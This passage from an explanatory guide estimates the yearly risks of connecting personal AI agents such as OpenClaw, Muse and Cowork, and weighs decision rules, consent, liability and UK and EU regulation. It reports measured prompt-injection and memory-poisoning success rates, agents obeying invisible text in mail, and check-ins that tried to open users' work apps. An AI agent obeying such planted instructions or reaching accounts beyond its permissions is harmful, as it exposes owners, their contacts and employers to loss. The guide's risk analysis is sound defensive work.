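| B | $64 → $33.40 | $100 → $37 | $460 → $73 |
| C | $203.20 → $36.20 | $563.20 → $36.20 | $4,163.20 → $36.20 |

The two controls cut the total by almost half or more in every case, so that conclusion still holds. Signing out also remains C's first step, because even if a leak from work mail cost nothing, it would save $100 a year in coding mistakes, far more than any of the other controls would save.

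The ranking of B's controls is much less certain. Blocking borrowers from the agent reduces B's risk more than the separate mailbox does only if the chance of misuse is above about 1 in 670 per loan. B assumed 1 in 500, but knows too little about the chance of misuse for that difference to mean much. Using both controls would be more sensible than spending time deciding which matters more. A's ranking is almost as uncertain, since it reverses if hidden instructions succeed less often than about 1 time in 1,350.

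C may not face a larger risk than B. If B's chance of misuse were ten times higher and C's leak cost a tenth as much, B's total would be $460 and C's would be $203.20. Several inputs can be wrong at once, so anyone comparing people should vary the inputs together.

### What the average hides

C's work mail has an expected loss of $400 a year, but C would almost never lose $400. In about 98% of years this route would cost nothing, and in the others it would usually cost $20,000. Over ten years, 200 hostile messages would arrive. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one leak would be:

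1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^200 ≈ 18%

A route that cost exactly $400 every year would have the same average but would be much easier to budget for. The estimate for each route is therefore more useful if it also includes the chance of at least one loss in a year and the worst plausible loss.

Averaging within a single input can also obscure a severe loss. B's $400 is an average over different kinds of misuse. It would be $400 even if 95 in 100 cases cost $20 each for an unwanted purchase and the other five cost $7,620 each because someone got into the bank account.

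Losses can also happen together. Someone who takes over a mailbox may get into the user's shopping and bank accounts the same afternoon. The expected losses can still be added up, provided each probability is right and no loss is counted twice, but a bad year becomes much worse. NIST advises giving higher priority to a risk that is likely to set off others. For a personal agent, that is usually the risk of someone taking over the main mailbox.

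The owner should list some harms separately and describe them in words instead of adding them to the sum. For example, a controlling partner might use the agent to find out where B plans to stay, and putting a price on that harm would obscure the danger.

### Why published attack rates aren't yearly chances

A measured attack success rate shouldn't be used as an owner's chance of harm in a year, because a test starts when the attack arrives and so doesn't measure how often attacks arrive. In *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), for example, Wang, Tu and colleagues designed and delivered every attack themselves. Their attacks on an unpoisoned OpenClaw had an average success rate of 24.6%, ranging from 10.0% to 36.7% across models. Using 24.6% as a yearly chance would mean assuming that exactly one such attack arrives each year, although a particular owner might face none or a hundred.

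The rate doesn't fit the formula's second input either, because several things must happen before a hostile message causes a loss. A's assumed 1 in 1,000 could be the product of three assumptions: the agent opens half of the messages, it obeys 1 in 100 of those it opens, and a fifth of the actions that follow cost A money.

1/2 × 1/100 × 1/5 = 1/1,000

A measured attack rate could replace only the 1 in 100. Using 24.6% instead would raise A's expected loss from personal mail from $30 to $738 a year, well beyond the tenfold range in the table. But that rate would apply only if all 20 messages were as good as attacks by people with experience of breaking into OpenClaw. That assumption seems far too pessimistic for an ordinary inbox, though it would be more reasonable for a journalist or a company director whom a capable attacker has singled out.

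Multiplying the probabilities of each stage can also give the wrong answer when the stages depend on each other. Wang and colleagues succeeded in planting a false memory in an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in 87.5% of attempts. In a separate test, they inserted the memory directly, and the agent then took the harmful action 60.0% of the time. The product is 52.5%, but attacks that had to complete both stages succeeded 44.2% of the time. One possible reason is that the false memories the agent rejected were the ones most likely to cause harm.

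Figures about people have similar limits. The estimate that about one in five US adults had snooped on someone's phone within a year counts people who snooped, so it doesn't give B's chance of misuse each time a device is lent.

B can't quickly learn the chance of misuse from experience alone. After 50 loans without any misuse, the true chance could still be as high as about 1 in 17, at the 95% confidence level. To show that it was below 1 in 500, B would need roughly 1,500 loans without misuse, which would take 30 years. B would also have to be sure of noticing any misuse.

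The number of exposures is much easier to find out. B can count loans for a month, and A can check the log to see how many tasks the agent did and how many it got wrong. The chance of a rare harm will remain a judgment, so a range is more appropriate than a single figure. The owner should repeat the estimate whenever a new connector, device, flatmate or job changes one of the routes.

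## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

With two controls each, persons A, B and C still had expected losses of $16.20, $37 and $36.20 a year. Whether these losses are acceptable also depends on what each person gains from the agent, how bad a rare loss would be and who would suffer it. There are several established ways to decide, and they can give different answers for the same person.

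### Four ways to decide

The simplest rule is to use the agent if its benefit exceeds the expected loss. If the agent saves A 10 hours a year and A values an hour at $20, the benefit is $200, about twelve times the remaining loss. The estimate left out stolen devices, stolen tokens and faulty add-ons, but even if they made the loss ten times larger, the benefit would still exceed it. It's best to apply the rule to each permission separately, because otherwise the benefit of one useful permission can justify granting several useless ones.

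This rule counts a dollar of loss the same whoever bears it. Suppose the agent saves C 100 hours a year on work mail and code, at $30 an hour. That's $3,000, six times the $500 expected loss from C's two work routes, so under the rule C should connect it. But C would get the free time, while the employer and its clients would bear most of the loss. The rule also works badly for losses that would ruin someone and for harms that can't sensibly be priced.

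A fixed limit rules out an activity however large its benefit. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, according to BowTiePro's *What is ALARP?*, and those in the bottom region are insignificant. Rishi Bhargava of Descope sets a similar limit for agents. He lets them research products but would never let one wire money, Tom's Guide reports. Many consumers seem to agree. In a survey cited by UK regulators, 66% trusted AI to compare prices and 11% trusted it to place an order, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026).

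The owner must be able to check whether a limit is being met. They can test "The agent can't get into my bank account", as long as the test includes indirect routes such as reset links. "No chance of losing my savings" would rule out online banking too, because no arrangement brings the chance to zero. Limits are also blunt. A ban on payments blocks a £3 parking charge as well as a £3,000 transfer, and it doesn't help the owner decide which of the many smaller risks outside the ban are acceptable.

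British workplace law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal explained in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949) that the person responsible must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and take the precaution unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly is not.

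Under this rule, a precaution can be required even if it costs more than it saves. A precaution that took $50 of B's time each year and saved $36 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably require it. HSE has no formula for how far the cost may exceed the saving, but the gap can be larger when the risk is larger.

Many cases are easy to decide, though. If B needs ten seconds to lock the agent before each of 50 loans, B would save $36 a year for about eight minutes of effort. If A already uses a separate mailbox, adding an approval prompt would save only $1.50 a year, so A can reasonably skip it if answering prompts would take ten minutes a week. The same rule can justify more than two controls. Working on copies of files takes little effort and would lower B's total from $37 to $17 and C's from $36.20 to $16.20.

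HSE usually judges whether a risk is ALARP by comparing the precautions with established good practice, and there is little of that yet for personal agents. Without it, someone has to weigh a risk against an inconvenience, with no common unit for the two. ALARP is also mainly a test of whether to add precautions, so an agent that nobody needs could pass if it had every reasonable safeguard. It is stricter than owners need to be about their own money, because its bias towards safety makes most sense when one person creates a risk and another would suffer from it, as with an employer and its workers.

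The last approach compares the agent with how the owner does the job now, since people also make mistakes, such as booking the wrong weekend. If A made a $60 mistake in one of every 500 tasks, doing the year's 500 tasks by hand would cost $60 in mistakes. The agent's mistakes and hostile mail together would cost the same before any controls.

A human assistant with the mailbox password could also get into the shop account. Mohammed Aboul-Magd of the technology company SandboxAQ recommends treating an AI assistant like anyone else and giving it only what it needs for the job, according to The National. But unlike a human assistant, an agent might obey invisible text in a newsletter, and a single email could make thousands of agents act against their owners on the same day. An agent may also add to the old risks instead of replacing them, since the owner usually goes on reading the same mail.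 Being safer than the present arrangement is little reason to accept an agent if that arrangement is itself insecure, such as a password on a sticky note.

None of the four works well alone. A sensible order is to set the fixed limits, take every precaution that isn't out of proportion, and then ask whether the benefit justifies the remaining risk. But all of this assumes that the owner has the right to accept that risk.

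### Whose risk it is

An owner can accept the risk of their own losses, such as $60 on a mistaken booking, in exchange for the agent's convenience. They can't accept risks on behalf of contacts, relatives, customers or an employer. A friend whose medical news ends up in the wrong email, for example, neither chose the risk nor gained any convenience from it.

Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) points out that access to an inbox may involve personal data about correspondents who have never used the service. The owner can't realistically ask all of them, but can consider what each sender would expect. An airline won't mind an agent reading its booking confirmation, but a friend who writes about a divorce might mind very much, as might the people in a Signal chat. A forwarding rule that accepts only messages from companies and the school keeps most personal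 messages away from the agent.

The owner can ask the people they live with for consent. That means telling a partner what the agent can read and do on a shared device, and accepting a refusal. Agreement from someone who is afraid to refuse isn't consent. Parents can decide for a young child, but the agent shouldn't have access to a teenager's messages unless the teenager agrees.

Offering to pay for any damage doesn't replace consent, because money can cover a customer's lost deposit but can't make a message private again. Only the employer can accept the risk to work systems, and only within the limits of what it has promised its own customers.

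### Providers' terms and payment rules

Anthropic's terms make users responsible for whatever Claude does, including in scheduled tasks, so an owner is responsible for an email the agent sent while they were asleep. The terms don't remove any claim a third party may have against the owner or Anthropic.

Consumer law can limit such terms. When Muse launched in the UK on 24 November 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026), which enforces consumer protection law, said that terms must be fair and contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. It added that Meta had made its terms fairer after discussions. Meta now commits to "reasonable skill and care" but still warns that Muse may not complete actions as intended, according to Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026). This commitment would presumably help someone harmed by Meta's carelessness,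 but not everyone whose order goes wrong.

Payment rules depend heavily on whether the customer authorised a payment, which is hard to determine when the customer authorised an agent to make it. US rules let people challenge unauthorised credit card charges and some billing errors. But KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports warnings from several large banks that shoppers who let an agent buy things may have to pay if it misunderstands them. For transfers from a bank account, US rules generally don't count a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. It's uncertain how this would apply when software makes the payment.

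Someone who asks an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget, but not necessarily the non-refundable fare or insurance the agent might choose within it. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* notes that there is often no record of which choices the customer approved, and that retailers such as Target already treat the agent's choices as the customer's own. The Legal Context Protocol would record each side's terms and hold expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

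In the UK, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act lets buyers claim against their card company for many credit card purchases between £100 and £30,000. According to Media Drum World, the consumer group Which? says it isn't yet known whether this protection applies to purchases made through an AI platform, but still recommends using a credit card. In *When AI spends our money, who pays*, the barrister Dunham points out that an agent might book a £2,000 holiday with a less protected payment method, and the holiday company might then collapse. An owner can reduce that risk by giving the agent one credit card and no other way to pay.

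In a trial run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, an agent used a safer kind of payment. It bought pizzas under an agreement with Lloyds Bank that capped each payment and the monthly total, and it never received the account's security details. Muse pays with the customer's bank card, which has no such built-in cap. The FCA has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments from agents at all, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. It also tells consumers to find out what protections, if any, they have (CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says*).

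### The household exemption

EU and UK data protection law exempts what people do purely for personal or household purposes. So someone who has an agent sort family mail or plan a birthday party normally has no duties to the guests under that law.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. It ruled in *Lindqvist* (2003) that the exemption didn't cover a church volunteer who put details about colleagues on a public website, and in *Ryneš* (2014) that it didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. The exemption probably wouldn't cover an agent that publishes friends' details either, or one that handles clients' mail for a self-employed owner.

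It also doesn't exempt the company that provides the agent. In its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, holds Meta responsible for making Muse comply with the law, and Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme with the regulator. A guest whose details leak may therefore have a complaint against the provider even if the host is exempt.

It may be hard to tell which provider is responsible, because one company can supply the agent, another the model and a third the connected app. In a report published early in 2026, the ICO listed this uncertainty among the new risks of AI agents. William Malcolm (2026) writes in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that the ICO's guidance is due in spring 2027. Until then, an owner shouldn't treat the exemption, which limits the owner's legal duties, as a sign that the guests have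 agreed.

### What regulators expected in 2026

British regulators published most of their statements on personal agents within a few weeks. On 30 October the DRCF published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom. Lewis Silkin reports that it warns agents may "amplify and accelerate risks and introduce new ones". On 16 November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers that it expects firms to contact regulators early, meet the rules before launch and check later changes against them. The FCA said Meta had declined a suggestion to test Muse in the FCA's trial scheme, though Meta said it had engaged constructively with regulators.

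A business that uses an agent to deal with customers has stricter duties. According to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the business is as responsible for the agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. Breaking consumer law can lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. A self-employed owner whose agent replies to customers should assume this applies to them.

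Regulators elsewhere have concentrated on security. In February, the Dutch data protection authority warned about OpenClaw, calling it a "Trojan horse", according to MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026). Hong Kong's privacy commissioner also warned about OpenClaw and similar tools, citing their autonomy and high-level access to systems (Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks*, 2026).

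The British statements put most of the duties on suppliers but don't guarantee users compensation. The CMA and ICO also advise people to start with limited access, look for controls over the agent's memory and think carefully before sharing information about other people.

### Should the maker or the user answer for the agent?

People who would hold the maker responsible cite its knowledge and control. The CMA notes that suppliers will always know far more than their customers about how an agent works and where it fails. Edgars Nemse, who runs the GenLayer Foundation, told The National that AI companies must do most of the repair work because the public can't check what goes on inside a lab. The maker also chooses the default settings, and changing one can protect every user at once. Joanna Smykowski, a New York attorney, told Live Science that she doesn't think a company can avoid responsibility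 by saying the AI acted on its own. Dunham says that buying through an AI should never leave someone with fewer rights than buying directly.

But users also control what the agent connects to, what they ask it to do and who can use the phone, and the maker can't see most of this. If makers paid for every loss, owners would have less reason to be careful, and careful owners would probably pay higher prices to cover the careless ones. The case for holding users responsible is even stronger with OpenClaw, because its developers don't run the owner's copy and can't switch it off.

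Both sides want the loss to fall on whoever could most easily have prevented it, so who bears it should depend on the cause. An owner who lent out an unlocked phone should pay for an unwanted order. xAI should be responsible for check-ins that tried to open people's work apps when nobody could turn the check-ins off. If an owner phrased a request badly and the agent could have asked what they meant, the owner and xAI might reasonably share the loss.

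Media Drum World warns that someone who taps yes on an approval prompt for a wrong order may find it harder to argue that the mistake wasn't theirs. Since people approve many harmful requests, a prompt could shift the blame to the owner without giving much protection. A maker shouldn't escape responsibility just by asking for approval more often, especially if the prompt hid the detail that mattered.

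A contact whose private message leaked had no control over how the agent was built or used. It seems unfair to make that person work out whether the owner or the maker was at fault before anyone remedies the harm.

### Verdicts for A, B and C

The table shows how the four rules apply to the three people if the agent is worth $200 a year to A and to B, and connecting the work accounts is worth $3,000 a year to C.

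| Rule | A | B | C's work accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit against expected loss | Use: $200 against $16.20 | Use: $200 against $37 | Connect: $3,000 against $500 |
| Fixed limits | Use, without access to the bank | Use, but keep it off the family tablet | Don't connect without the employer's permission |
| ALARP | Use, with every cheap control | Use, with the agent locked before each loan | Unclear: signing out gives up $3,000 to avoid a $500 loss |
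| Present alternative | Use: A makes mistakes too | Use for errands B would otherwise do in a hurry | Do the work by hand, or with a tool the employer has approved |

A can use the agent. With the separate mailbox, the copies and a quick lock before lending a device, the expected loss falls to $13.32 a year. Nearly all of that loss would fall on A, because the mailbox accepts mail only from chosen senders. A should still be able to afford the $1,500 that a successful attack was assumed to cost.

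B can use it with stated limits:

- The agent runs on B's own devices and never on the family tablet.
- B locks it before lending a device.
- It reads a separate mailbox that receives no family messages, and works only on copies of files.
- It can't buy anything without a PIN that the children don't know.
- B's partner knows what the agent can read and has agreed.

These limits leave a risk of about $17 a year. If misuse of a lent device were ten times as likely as B assumed, the total would be $53, still well below the benefit. But if B is afraid of the partner, the verdict is "do not connect", because no amount of saved time justifies that danger.

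C should not connect the agent to work mail or the code repository, because the risk isn't C's to accept. This holds even though two of the four rules might allow it, and it would still hold if the estimated loss were much smaller. If the employer approves an agent, the employer should make its own assessment. Meanwhile, C can use the agent for personal tasks, with the same controls as A, once the laptop has no work sessions, synced folders, saved work passwords or repository keys.

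### When to decide again

A decision to accept the remaining risk applies only to the setup that the owner assessed. According to Legal 500, a product update can change a legal assessment, even if the product's purpose stays the same, when it adds a data source, allows a new action or reduces human oversight. An owner should reconsider the decision after any of these changes, and also when their own circumstances change.

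| Change | What could be different |
|---|---|
| A new connector or permission | It may complete a route into another account |
| A new action, such as buying | A mistake that used to be harmless may cost money |
| A new default setting | The agent may ask less often, or its work may move elsewhere |
| A new job or client | If A's laptop gains work accounts like C's, the expected loss rises by $500 a year |
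| A new housemate or partner | If A's loans rise from 4 to 50 a year, that route goes from $3.20 to $40 |
| A separation | Someone who knows the passcode may now have a reason to misuse it |
| A new, sold or lost device | The old one may still be signed in |
| An incident, or new evidence about attacks | The assumed chances may be wrong |

For example, Anthropic moved new Cowork tasks to its own servers in October 2026. That may be safer for the user's computer, but anyone who had accepted the risk because the work ran on their own machine now faced a different risk.

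Reassessment can also justify looser limits. HSE accepts weaker controls when sound evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than people thought. If the log shows no wrong calendar entries for several months, for example, the owner could let the agent add events without asking. A log without incidents is weaker evidence about rare attacks, so it's a poor reason to give the agent access to a bank account.

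Some changes arrive in an update that the owner never reads about. The CMA therefore recommends checking the settings regularly as well as at sign-up. A reminder every three months would be reasonable. If the owner finds a new permission or default, they can disconnect the agent until they have considered it.
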